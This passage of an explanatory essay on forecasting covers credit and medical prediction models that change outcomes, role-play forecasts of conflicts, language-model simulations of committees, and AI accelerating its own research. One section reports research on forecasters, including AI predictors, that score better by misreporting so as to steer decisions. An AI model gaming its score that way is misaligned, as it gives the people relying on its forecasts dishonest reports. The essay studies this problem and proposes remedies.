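When the requirement holds, conditional forecasts also make retraining much easier. Default risk at each interest rate does not depend on the forecast, so the bank can estimate it once from enough data, without going through 10, 15 and 17.5. But the bank must sometimes offer every rate, because if it never offers risky applicants the low rate, it gets no data on how many of them would have repaid their loans at that rate.

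### Scores that reward wrong forecasts

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no reason to report it. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score (the squared error with a minus sign), reporting the true probability earns the highest average reward. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome.

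Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a dishonest forecaster scores better than an honest one. In terms of a bank, there might be two ways to recover an overdue loan. Method A succeeds 50% of the time and method B 25%, and the bank uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports these rates, so the bank chooses A and the forecaster's average score is −0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, so the bank chooses B and the average score is −0.19, which is better. The bank doesn't discover that the forecast for A was false, because it only tries B, for which the forecast was accurate.

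The forecaster gains because a 25% chance is easier to predict than a 50% chance, as with the coin. For a true probability p and a forecast f, the average squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Normally the second part is the same for every forecast, so the forecaster can reduce the total only by reporting honestly. But if the forecast influences the decision, the forecaster can also reduce the second part by steering the bank towards a more predictable option. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even when correct conditional forecasts exist. In some cases the forecaster gains by misreporting even the forecast for the option that the bank chooses.

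They describe several remedies.

- The bank can pay the forecaster mainly for the result. In the example, it could pay 1 for a successful recovery plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). Honesty then earns 0.65 on average and the lie earns 0.41. The bonus for accuracy has to be smaller than the difference in value between the options, or it could again reward the worse choice.
- It can estimate the unavoidable uncertainty from repeated cases and leave it out of the score. Both the honest and the dishonest forecaster would then average zero in the example, so the lie would gain nothing. This requires at least two comparable cases for each option, and a one-off election supplies only one.
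- It can choose at random some of the time and give more weight to results from options it rarely chooses. If it used method A in 10% of cases, each score for A would count ten times. The forecaster could no longer hide an error about A, but the bank would sometimes have to use a method it thinks is worse.

The first remedy removes the reason to misreport the forecast for the unused option in a way that changes the decision, but it does not make that forecast accurate.

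Researchers have found the same conflict in AI systems that answer questions about the future. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider a system that maximises a proper score and whose predictions can influence the world. As the title indicates, training that ignores this influence leads to self-consistent predictions. Such training treats the latest outcomes as given, as a bank does when it retrains its model.

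### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction can stay accurate after people act on it and still lead them to make worse decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival from past records and treats only patients with a good predicted chance of survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital doesn't treat them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

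The numbers in the table are illustrative. Half the patients have each type of tumour, everyone received radiotherapy before, and only fast-growing tumours respond to it. The last column shows the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that the model predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
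|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After the model | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

The model now distinguishes survivors better because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would count this as a success. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, such harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

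A hospital might make the opposite mistake and abandon a model that is saving lives. If doctors give a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, those patients' actual risk moves closer to everyone else's and the model's AUC falls. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of models that predict which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. Extra care for the high-risk patients can prevent their return, which makes the predictions wrong.

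Another common check is calibration, which tests whether 50% of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% actually survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, because only 30% now do. However, a successful policy also changes survival, so a model that led to one would fail too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where the treatment had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past policy of treating everyone or no one.

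A self-fulfilling model can also keep doctors from noticing that conditions have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a scarce form of life support to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. That life support may improve enough to save them, but the hospital would have no recent data showing this because none of these patients receive it. Retraining the model on new records would only confirm the old prediction.

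Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model's effect on patients with a cluster randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen doctors get the model, others don't, and their patients' outcomes are compared. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is not reliable, because other treatments and policies change over the same period. A bank could similarly measure how people react to its credit scores by using different scoring models in randomly chosen branches and comparing how applicants behave and how many default.

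## Conflicts between parties who respond to each other

A bank can measure how people respond to its credit scores because it has thousands of applicants, but a forecaster of a single dispute has no such record and no series of past values to extrapolate. For example, in 2001 the managers of CenturyTel, a regional American telephone company, offered to sell their mobile business to a larger company, Alltel. Alltel refused, then offered to buy all of CenturyTel at 40% above its share price. CenturyTel's board tried to prevent the takeover, so Alltel appealed directly to the outside shareholders.

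Each company's best move also depended on what the other would do next. To predict the result, a forecaster had to predict CenturyTel's reply to the offer, Alltel's reply to that, and so on. A forecaster with an 80% chance of being right at each step has only a 41% chance of being right four times in a row. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, gives these chains of action and reaction as one reason people forecast such decisions badly (*Role Playing*, 2001).

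Researchers can pool many conflicts to create a longer record, but *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future* reports that statistical models of international conflict have generally predicted poorly.

### Methods for a single conflict

Most organisations rely on unaided judgement, in which someone thinks about the situation and predicts what will happen. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) cites a 1987 survey of 59 forecasting practitioners about how their organisations predicted competitors' actions. The survey found that 85% of the organisations used expert opinion, 8% used formal game theory and 7% used role-playing.

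A game theorist lists each party's options, estimates how much each party values every outcome, and works out what each would choose if it expected the others to choose well too. For example, in 1975 Syria began to fill a reservoir on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Suppose that losing the water would harm Iraq by 8 units and bombing the dam would harm it by 5. Iraq would then carry out its threat, so Syria should expect this and release the water. If bombing would harm Iraq by 10 units instead, Iraq would not bomb the dam, and Syria should keep the water. The forecast therefore depends on how much bombing would harm Iraq, which the forecaster has to guess.

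With structured analogies, experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one is to the current conflict, and note how it ended. The forecast is the outcome of the most similar case. The method is of little use when nothing similar has happened before.

In simulated interaction, people role-play the opposing parties in a conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast. Unlike in an agent-based model, nobody has to write rules for how the parties behave, because the players decide what to do.

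### Playing out a conflict step by step

Armstrong and Kesten Green, who did most of the research described here, used roughly the following procedure.

1. The forecaster writes a description of about a page, covering the parties, their aims, their history and the issue between them, and usually lists the decisions that could end the conflict.
2. Each player receives a role and reads it before reading the description. The order matters. In an experiment with a law case, 47 pairs who read their roles first reached different outcomes from 47 pairs who read them afterwards.
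3. Players on the same side prepare together and then meet their opponents. They improvise but stay in their roles.
4. The session ends when the players reach a decision or run out of time. Each player then writes down the decision, or the one that would probably have followed if they had continued.
5. The forecaster repeats the exercise with new players. Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, half of them with a second version of the description. If eight of the ten end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike.

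One of the conflicts was a pay dispute between nurses and hospital management. Each group had two players for management, two for the union and one mediator. A new employment law had just taken effect at the time of the real dispute, so groups that failed to agree within 30 minutes had to accept the mediator's help. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the decision that the real parties had reached.

The players were mostly students with no special knowledge of the dispute. Armstrong recommends players who are somewhat similar to the real parties, but the little evidence he found suggests that casting is not critical. Green estimated that ten sessions would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of them for writing the description.

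### Results for eight conflicts

In the 2002 study, Green emailed 558 addresses, most belonging to game theorists, and received usable forecasts from 21 people. They had a median of six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and two game theorists. All the conflicts were real, but Green and Armstrong disguised most of them. Participants in all three groups read the same descriptions and chose from the same list of possible decisions.

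The takeover battle had four possible endings: a deal based on CenturyTel's offer, a deal based on Alltel's, a deal somewhere in between, or no deal. Alltel eventually bought just the mobile business, as CenturyTel had first proposed. None of the seven game theorists predicted this, but four of the ten simulated interactions ended this way. A forecaster who picked at random would have had a 25% chance of being right.

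The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker asks supermarkets to sell its goods | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
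| Alltel and CenturyTel | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages give each conflict equal weight. They cover 354 forecasts by students, 101 by 23 game theorists and 105 from simulated interactions. An earlier working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), instead reports 357 forecasts by students (32% right) and 102 by game theorists (31% right).

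Game theorists therefore did no better than students, and both did little better than chance. However, when Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be, the median answer was highest for game theorists, at 50%, compared with 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for students' unaided judgement.

Several sessions together were more reliable than one. The most common decision in the simulated interactions was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct in only three. The exception was the museum occupation, in which the real government gave in to the artists but most of the simulated governments did not.

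Experts on conflicts were right about a third of the time using unaided judgement. Green's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. Structured analogies raised the experts' accuracy to 45% in 60 forecasts. The method is therefore a reasonable second choice, particularly for someone who can't assemble players.

Simulated interaction seems to improve forecasts because the parties respond to each other, since knowing the roles is not enough. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for the museum and supermarket conflicts and asked them to discuss each situation from the parties' perspectives, then predict the decision. Their forecasts were almost the same as those of people who had not seen the roles. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a later test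 in which novices who thought through the roles were right 33% of the time and experts 31%, compared with 28% for chance.

The advantage may disappear when there are many parties. Students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom the party out of power will nominate for president. In the 12 contests up to 1984 for which opinion polls existed, the students were right eight times. Predicting that the leader in the polls would win was also right eight times.

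Simulated interaction can also produce conditional forecasts, because a party can run some sessions with one opening offer and some with another. The aircraft maker Lockheed used role-playing in this way to see how its main customers would react to design changes. But the eight conflicts can't show whether the method correctly predicts the response to an offer that nobody made, because they test only forecasts of what did happen.

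Managers may also reject a forecast that contradicts their own beliefs. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy played the managers of the competing companies. The behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what they expected that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had predicted what happened.

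### Objections to the studies

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts are a small sample. His main reply is that simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 2⁸, or about 0.4%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) also left out one conflict at a time from the five interactive ones in the first study, and simulated interaction still made 42% to 54% fewer errors than the game theorists. These checks make it unlikely that luck or a single odd case produced the result, but they do not show how large the advantage would be in other kinds of conflict.

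The number of forecasts is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Ten groups that act out the same dispute read the same description, so if it favours one decision, all ten forecasts will be biased towards that decision. The first study's statistical tests treated all the forecasts as independent, even though they concerned only six outcomes and many game theorists had made several forecasts each. The 0.4% calculation avoids this problem because it counts each conflict once.

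A more serious concern is that researchers may pick past conflicts with surprising endings, which make unaided judgement look bad. Armstrong himself had warned of this. In response, Green compared the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest, and simulated interaction reduced errors by similar amounts in the two groups (49% and 45%).

The table suggests that the choice of cases still affects how simulated interaction compares with unaided judgement. For the first three conflicts, which Armstrong had chosen for earlier research, students' unaided judgement was right in 11% of forecasts on average, well below chance, while simulated interaction was right in 55%. For the five that Green added, the averages were 43% for unaided judgement and 66% for simulated interaction, whose lead was 23 percentage points, compared with 44 for the first three.

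Hindsight could also have affected the lists of possible decisions, because Green and Armstrong compiled most of them after the conflicts had ended. The exceptions are the football and nurses' disputes, in which simulated interaction was right in 60% and 82% of forecasts. Those results are the best evidence that its success doesn't depend on hindsight. Armstrong also published his forecast of a football strike in a newspaper before the strike began.

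Other critics suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others. Green therefore chose three new conflicts of types that game theorists had studied, such as competition for a shared resource. Game theorists' forecasts were right 39% of the time for the new conflicts, up from 26% for the five earlier ones, but simulated interaction was right 63% of the time.

Green also left out a conflict from the first study. The directors of a drug company had to decide what to do about a dangerous drug called Panalba, and game theorists were right in 84% of forecasts, compared with 76% for role players. Green followed Armstrong in excluding this conflict because the directors did not negotiate with anyone. That is a sensible reason, and the exclusion makes little difference. With Panalba included, the averages over nine conflicts would be 37% for game theorists and 63% for role-playing.

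It is less clear whether the studies tested game theory itself. Green defined it as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. In the first study, he asked the game theorists how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students rated from 0 to 10 how far each answer applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts rated at least 3 were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More experience and more time did not improve accuracy either.

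Green concedes that he has no evidence that any of the game theorists built a formal model. His results are a good reason not to pay a game theorist for a quick opinion, but they provide little evidence about formal analysis based on careful estimates of what each side wants. The disguised one-page descriptions may also have put experts at a disadvantage by preventing them from using what they knew about the real people involved.

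Green (2002) wrote in *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to his critics, that it would be valuable for advocates of game theory to repeat the research. In 2005 he found no comparison of reasonable methods for forecasting such decisions except his own and Armstrong's. His second study found the same result on new conflicts, but replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be much stronger evidence.

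### Language models as the parties

A language model can play every role in a dispute within minutes, which would remove most of the cost of running role-playing sessions. Recent tests comparing these simulations with real outcomes have mainly used committees and parliaments, whose votes are on record.

In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to play members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The simulated members read economic data, debated the options and voted. Their decisions matched the real ones for 93.75% of meetings in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. But a forecaster who always expected the committee to repeat its last move, whether a rise, a cut or no change, would have been right at 12 of the 16. The real decisions may also have been in the models' training data.

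A similar system did less well over a longer period. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) tested it on 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.48. Interaction helped here too, since without the debate the score was lower and the simulated members predicted too often that rates would stay the same. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites another test, in which language models simulated votes in the European Parliament with a weighted F1 score of 0.793.

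Members of a committee have much more in common than Iraq and Syria did, so these results may not carry over to disputes. Other studies have found weaknesses that would matter more there. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean exercise in which citizens debated whether to complete two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens, each built from a real participant's survey answers, did not match the real panel's initial opinions and gave too little weight to other participants' arguments. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examined negotiations between language models and found that their picture of the other side was weaker and more self-centred than the conversation suggested. A simulation in which the players barely respond to each other would lose what seems to make simulated interaction work.

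Many simulations of international conflict have no real outcome to predict. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has language models play the same countries and organisations that American students played in four exercises. Agreement with the students would show that the models can imitate them, but not that either group can predict what governments would do. *TradeWar* (2026), which simulates a trade negotiation, explicitly says it is not meant to make predictions.

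War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that war games played by language models provide data about the models, not about human conflict. Critics could have made much the same objection to students playing generals and chief executives, but the students' forecasts were right twice as often as the game theorists'. Researchers can answer the objection by comparing the language models' decisions with real ones, as Green did for the students.

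Past conflicts are poorly suited to such a comparison because a language model's training data may include their outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know the outcome does not solve the problem. The study follows a conflict that began after the models' training ended, but it examines how coherently they reason about events rather than how well they play the parties. None of this work repeats Green's comparison. A direct test would have language models and students role-play the same unresolved disputes and would record both sets of forecasts before the outcomes were known.

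## Artificial intelligence that speeds up its own development

Language models can do some of the work of building language models, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. If this makes research faster, the next models arrive sooner and help even more. Aircraft production also sped up as workers gained experience, but it lacked this feedback because the aircraft did not help to design later ones.

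Anyone who extends the trend in AI progress has to make an assumption about how AI affects its own development. This effect may already be part of the trend, it may make the trend steeper, or a shortage of something else, such as computing power, may keep it weak.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. For each model it then fitted a curve of the form

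chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have to work for two hours, and may finish such a task in minutes.

The horizon depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that s is about 0.58, and on the same curve the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes. The estimate was also imprecise, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. METR attributed this to limited data.

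From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. METR noted at the time that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on only six models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

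These figures allow a rough test of extrapolation. In February 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The table extends this by 21 months, to November 2026.

| Method | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 50 minutes |
| Doubling every 7 months | 6.7 hours |
| Doubling every 5 months | 15 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours |
| Doubling every 3 months | 107 hours |
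| Measured | about 40 hours |

Extrapolating the trend from the full record gave a far better forecast than persistence, but it was still too low by a factor of six. A forecaster who relied on the six most recent models and took the middle of their range would have come close, though partly by luck, because the top of the range was seven times the bottom.

METR also changed its tasks in the meantime, so the first and last figures come from different tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks, for which METR estimated how long people would take. Timing ten attempts at a one-week task would take ten weeks of an expert's work, and a new model may be out by then.

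### Curves that start alike

If each doubling takes six months, three doublings take 18 months and ten take 60. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, three take about 16 months and ten take about 39. The difference between the two cases is less than two months after three doublings, but about 21 months after ten.

The table shows how many times the horizon has multiplied under four approaches to forecasting AI progress, each represented by a curve whose first doubling takes about six months.

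| Approach | Example | After 18 months | After 39 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trend | Every doubling takes six months | 8.0 | 91 |
| Slowdown with compute | Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 6.7 | 38 |
| S-curve | Growth levels off at 100 times the starting value | 7.5 | 48 |
| Automated research | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 10.4 | 1,000 |

After 18 months the highest figure is about 1.5 times the lowest. Measurements are too noisy to separate the curves at that point, because the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times its central estimate. After 39 months the highest figure is 26 times the lowest.

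A plain trend makes no explicit assumption about feedback. It would continue if AI's growing help just made up for research becoming harder, or if AI did not help at all. A second approach assumes that progress depends mainly on computing power, which will grow more slowly as chips, electricity or money run short. Like Wright's law, it ties progress to an input instead of to time. An S-curve assumes that some limit eventually outweighs any feedback. Its weakness is that the forecaster has to guess the ceiling, because the ceiling has almost no effect on the early data.

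The accelerating curve can't continue forever either. Its doublings never take more than 60 months in total, however many there are, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after five years. A time horizon could become infinite in a limited sense, if a model could do any task that a person can, however long. But progress can't be infinite, so even a forecaster who believes in the feedback needs to explain where it ends.

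Growth can also accelerate without any feedback. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. When two companies each grow at a steady but different rate, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises until the faster one dominates the total.

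In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked the curves on data it had held back. Three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated. Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. Partly for this reason, Epoch prepared the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all four. The test is good evidence that the slope had changed, but it doesn't show whether the slope would keep changing.

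### How the AI Futures Project models the loop

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a mathematical model in December 2025. The model represents the causes of progress, roughly as follows.

1. What AI can do depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
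2. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding in AI research.
3. Faster coding allows more experiments, but experiments also need computing power. How much researchers learn from each one depends on their skill at choosing experiments, and AI gradually takes over this task too.
4. The results make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute. Each further gain takes more research than the last because researchers find the easy improvements first.

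The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an important milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons to a length they judged sufficient. Their structural model therefore contains an extrapolation.

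In a simplified version, the loop speeds up if each doubling of effective compute raises research output by a larger percentage than it raises the research needed for the next doubling. Suppose each doubling raises research output by 50%. If the next doubling needs 35% more research than the last, it takes 1.35/1.5, or 0.9 times as long, as in the accelerating curve above. If it needs 65% more, it takes 1.65/1.5, or 1.1 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more.

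Nobody knows either percentage precisely, and the two cases differ by a factor of 26 after 39 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the project's dates a long way. Researchers can use the model to decide what to measure, mainly how much AI speeds up research and how much harder research gets.

### Inside Anthropic

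The best measurement of the first quantity comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

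METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

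The interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

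The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz adds that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Both a jump and a steeper slope would be structural breaks, but they lead to different forecasts. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year and has just risen by 20, a one-time jump implies a rise of 10 points next year, a steeper slope implies 20, and a feedback loop that is still strengthening implies more than 20.

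An index of this kind has no natural unit, so any statement about how fast it is rising is uncertain. Suppose that three models, each a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The second gain looks twice as large as the first. A different scale could keep the models in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, which would show no acceleration. METR's comparison avoids part of this problem by using the same index before and after October 2025. But a point gained this year may represent less ability than a point gained in 2024.

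Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes further limits that METR acknowledges. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the improvement in models' usefulness. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look fast by comparison.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI contributed about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, so compute growth does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

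Anthropic's employees report much larger effects, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because the company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was already sceptical of an earlier figure of 4. Taken literally, that figure would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, which Redwood Research considers very unlikely.

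Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, though his colleagues disagree with this conclusion.

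The argument depends on whether coding can replace other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, researchers could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests either that they now do research in a way that uses more code, or that much of the code is of little use. Now suppose more code can partly make up for less of the other work. In a common economic formula that weights the two equally, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

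Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If half the lines are padding, the real increase is fourfold and the formula gives 2. Even if the figure were correct for researchers, it would not measure AI progress, because their experiments still have to wait for computing power. Kwa's estimate is compatible with METR's but does little to confirm it.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen all of it remain unsure what it means.

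Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence for a forecast of rapid progress would help bring that progress about.

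METR's access was still valuable. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared private data with the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that the report understated the acceleration. A forecaster who relied on that report would have started from too low a rate.

### What could slow the loop down

Researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two views in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automated AI research. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated and accelerate rapidly. Others regard AI's help with research as an ordinary extension of the software tools engineers already use.

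Computing power is one possible bottleneck. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on scaling reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies that use 1% of their computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by moving resources from other uses, but once it reaches half of the total, they can at most double it without adding computing power. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

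Another limit is judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Some of METR's new tasks require this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI takes over everything except such decisions, the pace of development will depend on how quickly people make them.

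Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work, that benchmark horizons exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents' 50% horizon on this work is therefore only two or three hours, not a week.

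The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap between horizons on real work and on METR's tasks stays constant. A horizon of two and a half hours is a sixteenth of a working week, so it must double four times to reach a week. If horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they will reach a week about 14 months later than horizons on METR's tasks. Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

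At 50% success, the same company's data suggest faster progress. The 46% was up from 23% in March. If success on OpenAI's tasks falls with length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, this rise corresponds to a horizon six times as long and a doubling time of 2.7 months. Both results could be correct if agents now succeed more often on hard tasks but still fail too many easy ones. Researchers may also be giving agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's objection is strong against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of useful work, but it is weaker as evidence that progress is slow.

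Against these arguments, METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Its evidence is also more about AI assisting researchers than about AI automating their work. Employees said that AI mainly helps people do research, and by McCandlish's account METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Past progress at a lab where people still choose the experiments may not show how fast research would go, or what would limit it, once AI chooses them.

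### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities in 2027. Its authors later said they had never been confident of that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

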